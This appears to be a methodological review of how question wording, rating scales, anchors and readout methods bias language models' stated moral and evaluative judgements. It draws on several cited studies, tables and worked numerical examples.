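Another test by Huang supports this. It flips the question by asking about the other course of action instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals, and neither remaining value was clearly different from zero. Its word effect went from −0.03 to −0.29, showing a new preference for the word "no". Sonnet 4.5's word effect grew from −0.70 to −0.85. These biases therefore depend on both the model and the particular pair of questions, so a researcher can't apply a correction from Huang's results to a different questionnaire.

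### A reference scale without yes or no

Huang calculates stance, θ, from ratings of the two courses, without a yes-or-no question. Positive values indicate a preference for the cost-benefit course. The rating question had 24 forms, which combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings (whether the course was acceptable, was right, or should be taken), two directions for the scale and the two courses. Huang rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 before averaging them.

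With sampling noise removed, the typical spread in stance between forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. It would be zero if the forms were perfectly equivalent. Stances differed much more between dilemmas, with a gap of at least 1.35 between the highest and lowest in every configuration. Noise from asking the same form again explained only about 10% of the variation between forms in the median configuration.

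We can use the stance to check whether a small average bias means that the model is robust or only that its answers are saturated. Huang's fitted curve, with shift m and width s, predicts a bias of σ(m/s) − σ(−m/s) for a dilemma on which the model is exactly undecided. The table gives this predicted bias for three configurations with word effects close to zero.

| Configuration | Dilemmas on which the model is nearly undecided | Average word effect | Predicted word effect when exactly undecided (95% interval) |
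|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 17 of 18 | +0.01 | −0.05 (−0.22 to +0.11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 3 of 18 | −0.06 | −0.53 (−0.63 to 0.00) |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | 7 of 18 | −0.06 | −0.34 (−0.94 to +0.07) |

GPT-5.4 mini's answers could have been swayed in many cases but mostly weren't. Gemini 3 Flash clearly favoured one answer on nearly every dilemma, so few of its answers could have been swayed. The best estimate is that it would lean strongly towards "no" on a truly open question. The data for Opus 5 are consistent with almost anything from no bias to a near-total one. Huang calls GPT-5.4 mini "genuinely robust" in the main text, but rightly adds in the supplement that failing to detect a bias doesn't show that there is none.

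A researcher comparing two similar lies should therefore test the wording on cases about as close to the model's dividing line as those two.

### Does reasoning remove the habits?

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. With "yes" first, the bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 for Opus 5.

Reasoning had mixed effects elsewhere. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect, from −0.13 to −0.02, but hardly changed the word effect, which went from −0.15 to either −0.16 or −0.11, depending on how strictly the program read the answers. The strict version rejected 2,400 answers, nearly all because the model had emphasised the answer and put a full stop inside the emphasis. In GPT-5.4 mini, which had almost no bias towards "yes" without reasoning, a little reasoning created one of +0.19, and more reasoning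 reduced it to +0.11. Luna's yes-or-no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, while its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22.

The name of a reasoning setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its replies and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. Even with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. Studies that compare a model "with reasoning" and "without reasoning" should therefore report how many reasoning tokens it used.

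A model's response habits can change even when its name and settings don't. Between June and August 2026, an order effect in Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning off roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its yes-or-no bias stayed at −0.27. That change was measured on few matched questions, so its size is uncertain. A researcher who collects one version of a question in June and the flipped version in August could mistake a change in the service for a response habit.

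### Averaging over flipped questions

The obvious remedy is to ask both versions of a question, in both orders, and use z. If a habit raises p₊ and lowers p₋ by the same amount, it cancels out of z. For the invented model above, z is −0.2 whether b is −0.4 or zero. This method takes little effort and works with counted answers alone.

Averaging works less well when the habit is very strong. A model that says "no" to everything gets z = 0 for every dilemma, which looks like perfect neutrality but contains no information. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning came close to this. Its z scores had a correlation of only 0.70 with the decisions it stated in its own words, the lowest of the 21 configurations with such data, while its graded ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those decisions. Averaging removed the bias but couldn't recover the differences between dilemmas that the near-constant "no" had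 hidden. A study should therefore report b alongside z. If b is close to −1 or 1, a different kind of question is better than more averaging.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang's other remedy is to remove the answer options. The model reads the dilemma and describes in its own words what it would do. A second model then classifies the reply by which course of action it describes, or as making no clear choice, without evaluating the dilemma itself.

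The models rarely hedged, even when nothing forced them to choose. Two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, gave the same clear verdict on 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and disagreed only about whether a reply had made a choice at all. Reordering or renaming the judging categories never reversed a verdict.

The resulting scores matched the graded scale fairly well. Huang calculated their correlation across the dilemmas for each configuration, and the median was 0.87. The median correlation between the free-text decisions and z was also 0.87.

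A free-text reply, like a yes-or-no answer, still shows only which way the model leans, not how strongly. Each configuration had 12 wordings per dilemma, most of them asked five times, and even 60 identical choices can't show whether the decision was easy or difficult.

### Are graded ratings the better reference?

Huang treats the graded scale as the reference, so when a yes-or-no answer conflicts with it, he takes the yes-or-no answer to be at fault. Huang's argument is that the ratings varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, while yes-or-no biases reached 0.9. These two measures are roughly comparable, because a single yes-or-no question gives z + b or z − b, which differs from the pair's average, z, by the size of the bias, b.

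But 0.9 is the most extreme case. In 14 of the 23 configurations, including every GPT and Gemini one, the average yes-or-no bias with "yes" first was smaller than the spread between the graded forms. This comparison slightly favors the yes-or-no answers, because biases in opposite directions on different dilemmas cancel out in the average, while the spread can't cancel. Even so, the evidence that ratings are much steadier than yes-or-no answers comes mainly from Claude models, especially Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

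A small spread also doesn't rule out an error that all the forms share. All 24 require a numerical rating. Subtracting one course's rating from the other's removes a general tendency to give high or low numbers, but not, for example, a tendency to give very low ones to any course that involves killing, whatever the reason. Requiring a number can also exclude some answers. In 118 replies, 81 of them about assisted suicide, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the dilemma but declined to rate it on a numerical scale. These replies are missing from its scores, though on assisted suicide the refusal may be part of the model's view.

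The best evidence for the graded scale is a case where one model disagreed with all the others. In a dilemma based on the Rwandan genocide, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99, while every other configuration was below zero. The rating reflected a real feature of how the model responds, rather than a misreading of the scale. The model gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it also chose the sacrificial course when answering in its own words.

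Agreement of this kind rules out some errors, such as a bias tied to one word or one end of a scale, but it doesn't prove that the scores measure a moral judgement. A correlation of 0.87 across 18 dilemmas leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, and much of the rest may come from clear cases, on which any sensible readout would agree. The readouts all come from the same model, so if training made it avoid certain topics, that could affect its ratings, yes-or-no answers and free text alike. Because the dilemmas are well known, the model may also be repeating a published verdict.

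Huang's design varies the question but not the story, so it can't show whether a model's answers change when the morally relevant facts do. A model that judged each dilemma only by how violent its wording was could get nearly identical scores from ratings, balanced yes-or-no questions and free text. A researcher would have to rewrite the story to detect this.

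## How much do the scale and its anchors move a stated rating?

Changing only the rating scale moves a model's rating by about a tenth of the scale's length on average, at least for ratings of political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. That shift is nearly as large as the gap between the ratings of the original lie and the costlier one in the running example. Huang limited such effects by averaging over two scales in both directions, but many studies use a single scale.

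Anyone who writes a rating scale has to make several choices.

| Part of the scale | Running example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 7 | 5, 11 or 101 |
| Allowed values | Whole numbers | Decimals |
| Sign | All positive | −3 to +3 |
| Direction | Higher is worse | Higher is better |
| Endpoint labels | "Not at all wrong", "extremely wrong" | "Immoral", "moral" |
| Midpoint | 4, without a label | A point labelled "neutral", or no midpoint |

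The choice of scale affects people's ratings too. In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues found that people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than from 0 to 10, even though the words at the ends were the same. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) explains that negative numbers led people to read the low end as the presence of an opposite quality, whereas they read 0 as the absence of the quality.

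### The same texts on 16 scales

Jo and colleagues tested whether language models are just as sensitive. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The study used 16 scales, covering every combination of format (whole numbers or decimals), length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and range (centred on zero or without negative numbers).

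To compare ratings from different scales, the researchers normalised them. If a scale runs from a to b, a rating r becomes

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

so a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes 0.83. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect. There were 40 such pairs, of which 24 differed in length, eight in format and eight in sign. For each pair of scales s and t, they computed two measures of scale sensitivity over the N texts:

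numerical sensitivity = (1/N) Σ |z on scale s − z on scale t|

semantic sensitivity = (number of texts whose category differs between s and t) / N

The categories are the lower, middle and upper thirds of the range from 0 to 1. For toxicity, they mean "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic". A rating can change category by moving only from 0.30 to 0.36, or stay in the same category while moving from 0.70 to 0.95.

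| What changed | Average shift in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The share of texts that changed category depended much more on the subject than on the choice of model. It was 8% to 10% for film reviews, 13% to 15% for news sentences and 29% to 40% for comments rated for toxicity.

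Clearer criteria did not help. The researchers repeated the test with rubrics that split each concept into parts (for toxicity, these included insults, threats and profanity) and described what counts as evidence for each. Average sensitivity to each part of the scale changed by less than 0.01. Raising the reasoning level from lowest to highest helped slightly, reducing the average shift in the three open-weight models by between 0.006 and 0.016. But for Qwen, the share of texts whose category changed with the scale's length rose from 19.1% to 22.0%. The most likely explanation is that the shifts come less from judging the text than from turning the judgement into a number.

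Some of the measured sensitivity is probably sampling noise, since the three open-weight models ran at temperature 1. A repeat of the test would need a pair of identical scales as a baseline to measure that noise.

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found similar effects when models graded other models' answers. Shifting only the numerical range in the prompt lowered normalised scores by 7.5 points out of 100 on Arena-Hard, a collection of open-ended requests. Scores were more sensitive to the range on tasks that called for judgement than on those with checkable answers, so moral ratings may well be among the more sensitive.

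### How much of the change is rounding?

Subtracting 1 from a rating on a 1 to 5 scale and multiplying the result by 2.5 converts it to a 0 to 10 scale. Doubling the rating instead would turn a 1 ("not at all wrong") into a 2 rather than a 0. With the correct conversion, a 2 becomes 2.5, which isn't available on a whole-number scale.

Suppose a model's judgement of a lie corresponds to 0.36 on the normalised range, and the model rounds to the nearest allowed point. On the scale from 1 to 5, the exact value is 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44, so the model writes 2. That normalises to 0.25, which falls in the lower third and counts as "not wrong". On the scale from 0 to 10, the exact value is 3.6, so the model writes 4. That normalises to 0.40, which falls in the middle third, so the same judgement now counts as "moderately wrong".

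With these two scales, rounding changes the category only of judgements between 0.35 and 0.375 or between 0.625 and 0.65, which would be 5% of judgements if they were spread evenly. The share is larger for coarser scales, and reaches 25% for a 3-point scale paired with a 5-point one. Averaged over the four scale lengths that Jo and colleagues used, rounding alone would change the category of about 13% of evenly spread judgements. The observed figure for whole-number scales was 21.5%.

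The same kind of estimate works for the switch between decimals and whole numbers. If judgements were evenly spread, rounding them to a 3-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average, and the observed shift was 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move them by about 0.013, but the observed shift was 0.078. So rounding could explain most of the change on the coarsest scales and very little on the finest.

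Finer scales aren't always better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 0-to-5, 0-to-10 and 0-to-100 scales on tasks that included toxicity, and found that models agreed best with people on the 0-to-5 scale.

### Why negative numbers suit wrongness poorly

Wrongness, like toxicity, runs from none to a lot, whereas political leaning and sentiment each run between two opposites with a neutral point in the middle. A wrongness scale from −10 to +10 leaves it unclear whether a harmless act should get −10 or 0, because a harmless act isn't the opposite of a wrong one.

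The models put 12% to 22% of the comments in the upper third for toxicity on decimal scales without negative numbers, and 47% to 52% on decimal scales centred on zero. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", although the instructions were to give the lowest score to a text that showed no toxicity.

The same effect would distort a comparison between two lies. Suppose a model rates them 8 and 16 on a scale from 0 to 20, which normalise to 0.40 and 0.80. If it treats 0 as "not wrong" on a scale from −10 to +10, it will rate them 4 and 8, which normalise to 0.70 and 0.90. Both lies then look very wrong, and the gap between their normalised ratings is half as large.

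Toxicity is the closest concept in this study to moral wrongness, but the two differ. A polite lie can be more seriously wrong than a rude comment. Jo and colleagues also point out that toxicity was their only one-ended concept, so another difference between the tasks might explain the result. Still, there is little reason to risk using negative numbers in a wrongness rating.

A scale from "extremely immoral" to "extremely moral" runs in two directions from neutral, so negative numbers fit it well. Problems arise when a scale mixes how moral an act is with how acceptable it is. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, a 7 meant that a situation was entirely acceptable or praiseworthy. A harmless act and a heroic one would both get a 7, so the rating can't distinguish them.

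### Reversing the scale

A researcher can cancel some of these effects by reversing the scale and averaging the two sets of ratings. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) did this with a questionnaire on utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever brings the most well-being overall. Fifteen models rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people.

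The original instructions explained only points 1, 4 and 7. People can see that the other numbers lie in between, but models are sensitive to which options a prompt mentions, so the researchers wrote six versions that listed every option. Some used numbers, with 7 meaning "strongly agree" in one version and "strongly disagree" in another. Others used only words, in both orders. Replies differed significantly between prompt versions (p = 0.022), though this doesn't show that the original's three labels caused the difference.

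Reversing the scale works like flipping a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model's judgement is r, but it adds h to every number it writes. On the ordinary scale, it writes r + h. On the reversed scale, where r becomes 8 − r, it writes 8 − r + h, which converts back to r − h. Averaging r + h and r − h cancels h and leaves r.

Averaging the two ratings fails near the ends of the scale. If r is 6 and h is 2, the model can't write 8 on the ordinary scale, so it writes 7. On the reversed scale it writes 4, which converts back to 4. The average is 5.5, half a point too low. A model that always wrote 7 would average 4 and look neutral, like a model that says "no" to everything.

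Marraffini and colleagues guarded against this by checking the variance of the replies, and dropped five of their 30 measurements (two sets of statements for each model) because the variance was too high. They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram. But they pooled the replies to different statements, so a model that firmly accepted some statements and firmly rejected others could also have a high variance. A better check would compare the ordinary and reversed ratings of the same statement.

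The direction of a scale may matter less than its number of points. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three small models how far they agreed with statements about gender, using scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points in both directions. The number of points affected the spread of answers more than the direction did, and the two-point scale differed most from the rest.

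### Anchors as labels and anchors as earlier numbers

Researchers use the word "anchor" both for a label on a scale and for a number that someone saw earlier. In the psychology of judgement, anchoring is the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

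The best-controlled tests of how anchors affect model ratings don't involve morality. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 texts, such as summaries and stories, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said the text was a revision and gave a score supposedly from an earlier review. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it contained no information about the text.

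The note lowered the average rating of all eight models, and the drop was clear for seven. Ratings fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude's drop is about 14% of the scale, which is more than the typical effect of changing the scale itself.

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. For one story, the probability that GPT-4.1's rating started with a 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero when the note appeared, and the first digit became a 4. This happened almost equally whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the model may have been responding to the information that the text had needed revision. For one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27, which looks much more like classic anchoring.

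Telling the model to analyse the summary step by step increased the total drop from 0.43 to 0.63. A warning to disregard the earlier score removed that score's effect on the rating, but the note still lowered the rating by 0.46. A researcher who wants independent ratings has to keep earlier scores out of the prompt, even though lowering a rating because an earlier reviewer was unimpressed isn't obviously irrational.

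Seeing an earlier case could also shift a rating, even if that case comes with no number. Parducci found in 1968 that people judge a bad deed less harshly after reading about a worse one. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites this result when discussing its limitations, because its experiments presented each moral scenario to the models separately and so couldn't detect such an effect.

The emotion study rewrote everyday situations so that the narrator did the same thing but felt a positive or a negative emotion. On average, Qwen-3-8B rated the positive versions 1.21 points more acceptable than the originals and the negative versions 1.15 points less acceptable. The paper's main text describes the ratings as independent, but the prompt in its appendix shows all three versions of a situation together and asks the model to compare them. Showing them together makes it clear that only the emotion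 varies, which may lead the model to exaggerate its effect.

A researcher could easily test this with the lies by having the model rate the original lie alone, after a milder lie, and after a much worse one, starting a fresh conversation each time. If the three ratings differ, the researcher should show every case alone.

### Favourite numbers and crowded ends

Models often use only a few points of the scale they are given. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) calls this heaping. When Llama-3.3-70B rated how negative political adverts were, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), models strongly favoured the third of four quality grades and never used the lowest, possibly because human reviewers rarely give it and so models have seldom seen it. Allowing fractions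 helped some models but not others.

Jo and colleagues also found that ratings clustered at whole numbers and midpoints, even on scales that allowed decimals. Merzlyakova and colleagues' models, however, seldom chose the midpoint when a story didn't contain enough information to answer a gender question, though a person might. They often chose strong agreement or strong disagreement, and these ratings averaged out to near zero.

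A favourite number may be just a response habit. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tries to measure such habits by asking the model for random numbers. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. The method lowers the scores of numbers that come up too often and raises those of the rest:

corrected score of y = original score of y + λ × [ln(uniform probability of y) − ln(probability of y when asked for a random number)]

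The scores here are logits, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the model that rated the original lie, when asked for a random number from 1 to 7, picks 6 with probability 2/7, twice the uniform rate, and picks the other six numbers equally often. With λ = 1, the probabilities change as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Rating | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
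| After correction | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The modal rating falls from 6 to 5, while the expected rating falls only from 5.65 to 5.53.

It is hard to know how strong the correction should be for moral ratings, because the researchers chose λ using a separate set of examples from the same task, and nobody has a comparable list of correct wrongness ratings. The method also assumes that a preference for 6 in a random-number game carries over to rating lies.

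A model's ratings can also fall in a narrow range for reasons other than the scale. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) had people and GPT-4o-mini rate actions from −4 to +4. People gave an average of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and the model gave 3.70. When the debts came before food for the person's children, the human average fell to −0.32, but the model gave 3.81. Crowding at the top of the scale can't explain this, because the model's rating had room to fall. The model either missed the change or gave it little weight.

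### Can better prompts restore the range?

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, argue that models' moral ratings have a narrower range than people's partly because of poor prompts. They collected ratings of 144 short scenarios from 727 Americans on the same scale from −4 to +4, then compared several ways of getting a distribution of ratings from a model. The usual way was to ask for a rating 500 times. The alternatives were to ask once for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, or once for the share of people who would choose each point.

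As in the earlier studies of stated distributions, asking a model directly about people's answers generally worked better than repeated sampling. The best way to ask varied by model. GPT-5 did well when asked for shares, while Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better when asked for means and standard deviations.

Dillion and colleagues also object to some of the rewritten scenarios in the earlier study, such as one in which someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People found these confusing and disagreed about them more, which makes the human average a poor target. When Dillion and colleagues used their own, clearer rewrites, the models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.89 to 0.95. Their criticism of the kitten scenario is fair, but the scenario about debts and food is easy to understand.

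The restored range describes human answers, though. A model might estimate that people's ratings of the doctor's lie average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and still rate the lie 6 every time. The estimate is useful for predicting survey results, but it doesn't spread out the model's own verdicts or show whether the model distinguishes two lies that it rates the same.

### Do expected ratings escape these effects?

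An expected rating, which averages the scale's points weighted by the model's probability for each, reduces the effect of rounding but not the other effects of the scale and its anchors. For the lie with a judgement of 0.36, a model could divide its probability between the two nearest points, so that the expected rating falls between them.

| Scale | Probabilities | Expected rating | Normalised |
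|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.56 on 2, 0.44 on 3 | 2.44 | 0.36 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.40 on 3, 0.60 on 4 | 3.60 | 0.36 |

The two scales now agree exactly, although the most probable ratings still fall in different categories. But they agree only if the model spreads its probability in the right proportions. If it puts 0.99 on 2 and 0.01 on 3, the expected rating on the shorter scale is 2.01, and nearly all of the rounding error remains.

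Larger models may be worse in this respect. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, two Llama models rated how much fear of immigration a text expressed, and both gave a 6 very often. Averaging smoothed the larger model's scores less because it was much more confident in its most probable rating.

Averaging over a model's possible ratings doesn't correct for a change in how it reads the scale. If a model reads 0 as "not wrong" on a scale from −10 to +10, the whole distribution of its ratings shifts upwards, and so does the average. A number seen earlier can also shift the average. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the wheel-of-fortune experiment with new questions and six small, older models, and computed the expected answer from the probabilities of every percentage from 0 to 100. Seeing 65 instead of 10 usually raised the expected answer, typically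 by about 7 percentage points. However, these were factual questions, and each prompt also asked whether the true figure was above or below the number, which gave the number extra weight.

Jo and colleagues analysed only the ratings that models wrote, so their study doesn't show how much of the average shift of 0.10 would remain with expected ratings. Using expected ratings might greatly reduce the shift on the coarsest scales, where rounding could explain most of it.

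### Turning free text into a rating

Another option is to let the model answer in words and then convert the answer to a number. Semantic-similarity rating does the conversion without asking a language model for a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) used it to turn comments about products into ratings from 1 to 5, by comparing each comment with five example statements the researchers had written, one for each point on the scale.

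Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, describes one version in detail. An embedding model, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, processes the reply and the five statements. The next step computes the cosine similarity s between the reply and each statement, which is higher the more alike their lists are. These similarities tend to be very close together, even for statements with opposite meanings, so the method stretches them to run from 0 to 1 and converts them to probabilities:

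stretched similarity = (s − smallest s) / (largest s − smallest s)

probability of point i = exp(stretched similarity of i / τ) / sum of the same expression over all five points

A smaller τ concentrates the probability on the best match. The final rating is the expected rating, rounded to a whole number.

Suppose a model's comment on the lie has similarities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.85 with the statements for points 1 to 5. Stretching turns these into 0, 0.25, 0.63, 1 and 0.88. With τ = 0.2, point 4 gets a probability of 0.58 and point 5 gets 0.31. The expected rating is 4.2, which rounds to 4.

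The example statements are also anchors, and their wording can greatly affect the rating. In a pilot test with 17 short texts, Vera Pichardo compared formal statements ("I am very dissatisfied") with more natural ones ("Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time"). With the best settings for each, the formal statements gave the expected rating for nine texts and the natural ones for 14. This gain of 29 percentage points is a difference of only five texts.

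In a larger test with 69 texts, the method gave the expected rating about two thirds of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. It did best on satisfaction (nine of ten texts) and worst on importance (three of nine). Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 directly to rate the same texts was more accurate, at 87%. Vera Pichardo therefore argues for the method on the grounds of independence, since the model that writes the reply doesn't also score it.

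None of these texts involved moral judgements, which would probably be harder. If the statement for "extremely wrong" mentions violence, a comment that condemns a lie just as strongly may get a milder rating because it is about a different subject. The stretching step also gives every reply a rating, even when the model declined to judge the lie, because one statement is always the closest. The researcher therefore has to remove such refusals first.

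## Which readout comes closest to human judgements?

Scores that average over a model's possible answers usually match human ratings better than a single written rating does, but the best evidence for this comes from ratings of words and political texts. Nobody seems to have published a direct test for morality, which would give a model one prompt about cases that people have already rated and compare several readouts of its answer. In the largest comparison on moral topics, ratings stated after reasoning did better than log-probabilities, but the question changed as well as the readout.

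### What agreement with people can show

People's average ratings are a useful standard because they don't depend on how anyone reads a model's output. If a model's concept of wrongness is close to people's, a good readout should match those ratings better than a noisy or biased one. But if the concept is different, improving the readout may make the match worse. Suppose a model treats disloyalty as trivial, but a tendency to give middling ratings hides this. Correcting for that tendency would move the model's scores away from people's.

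Kirgis found that models, on average, rated disloyal acts as less wrong than Americans did, and that for most companies, larger models were further from the human averages overall. A readout that brought these models' ratings closer to people's might just be a less accurate measure of the models' verdicts.

Human averages aren't correct answers either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) lists some short cases from the collection Kirgis used, with people's average ratings on a five-point scale. A man who stops his wife from leaving home or seeing other people and a woman who spray-paints the steps of a courthouse both got 3.3. A model that rated the man's behaviour much worse than the woman's would score lower on agreement, though few people would call that a defect.

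The average human ratings also contain some sampling error. Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their participants into two random halves, and the two averages for a scenario differed by 0.23 points on a scale from −4 to +4. The average over all participants should typically be off by about half that. This error is small, but many differences between readouts are also small.

### Reasoned ratings against sentence completion

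In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and several small open-weight models, against two international surveys. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 things are, such as divorce, bribery and terrorism. In the Pew survey, people in 39 countries said whether eight things were morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. The researchers averaged the answers for each country and topic and rescaled them from −1 to 1. This gave 1,045 averages from the first survey and 312 from the second.

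To get a stated rating, they asked the model to recall a country's norms about the topic, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture, and write a score from −1 to 1. They averaged the scores from five replies sampled at temperature 0.7.

To calculate the log-probability score, the researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "In Germany, divorce is". They compared how likely it was to continue with a positive phrase and with its opposite, for example "right" and "wrong". They averaged ten of these comparisons, which combined two sentence forms with five pairs of phrases.

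The stated ratings had the higher correlation with the survey answers for every model on both surveys.

| Model | World Values Survey, log-probability | World Values Survey, stated | Pew, log-probability | Pew, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
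| o1-mini | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The gain averaged 0.098 on the World Values Survey, with little variation between models. On the Pew survey, it averaged 0.168 and ranged from 0.053 to 0.323.

Both methods use prompts about a country's norms, so the study measures how well models predict survey results, not what their own verdicts would be. The correlations also mix differences between topics with differences between countries. A model could do fairly well just by rating divorce as more acceptable than terrorism in every country.

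### Does the readout explain the gain?

Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning improves the models' judgements. It may do so, but the two procedures differ in several other ways.

The most obvious difference is that one prompt asks what a culture finds acceptable, while the other gives the model a sentence to complete. After "In Germany, divorce is", the most natural next word might be "legal" or "common", so the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" partly reflect how such sentences usually continue.

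The stated rating also benefits from averaging. The five scores for one country and topic had an average variance of 0.12. The researchers don't report how much the averaged scores varied across items, but suppose their standard deviation was 0.6, for a variance of 0.36. Single replies would then have a variance of 0.36 − 0.12/5 + 0.12 = 0.456, and their average correlation with the World Values Survey would be about

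0.77 × √(0.36 / 0.456) = 0.68

This is hardly better than the 0.67 for log-probabilities, so a researcher who asked for one reasoned rating instead of five might see almost no gain.

For models that hide their token probabilities, the "log-probability" was itself an estimate from counted answers. The researchers sampled a single token 20 times and used the formula

estimated log-probability = ln[(count + 1) / (20 + 2)]

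A count of 0 gives −3.09 and a count of 20 gives −0.05. The formula therefore can't distinguish a phrase with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a million. If the model always starts with some other word, both phrases get −3.09 and the behaviour looks neutral. "Morally good" and "morally bad" also start with the same word, so the first token doesn't distinguish them. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted such phrases.

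This crude estimate probably isn't the main reason for the gain, though. The researchers ran six open-weight models themselves and could read the real probabilities, and the average gain for those models was still 0.096 on the World Values Survey and 0.190 on the Pew survey.

Some choices may instead have moved the stated ratings further from human judgements. If a program couldn't find a score in a reply, it recorded 0, the middle of the scale. The settings also ended each reply at 150 tokens or at the first blank line, so a model that left a blank line after its first step would have been cut off before giving a score. The researchers didn't report how often this happened.

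*EvalMORAAL* therefore gives good evidence that its whole reasoning procedure predicts these surveys better than its sentence-completion procedure, but it doesn't show that written ratings are better than option probabilities. To test that, a researcher could keep the reasoning prompt, record the probability of each possible score at the end of each chain of reasoning, and compare the probability-weighted average score with the score the model writes.

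### The same prompt, read in different ways

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* comes closer to such a test, but it uses political texts instead of moral cases. Five open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families rated, from 1 to 9, how much fear of immigration a survey answer expressed, how negative a campaign advert was, and how much a member of Congress was grandstanding (making political statements instead of seeking information).

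The human standard came from people who had read two texts at a time and picked the stronger one. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text i a score z_i such that

P(text i beats text j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time, and a text that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time.

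The researchers also had the language models compare pairs of texts and scored those choices in the same way. These pairwise scores were better than the ratings the models wrote, but the expected rating, computed from the same prompt as the written ratings, was better still. It beat the modal rating in nearly every set-up for adverts and speeches and in most set-ups for immigration. This agrees with Wang, Zhang and Choi's results on text quality. The paper describes the improvement over the modal rating only in words, so its size is unclear.

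The prompt could matter at least as much as the readout. Adding five scored examples to the rating prompt raised the rank correlation of Qwen-2.5-7B's expected ratings with the human immigration scores from 0.63 to 0.81. (Rank correlation compares only the order of the texts.)

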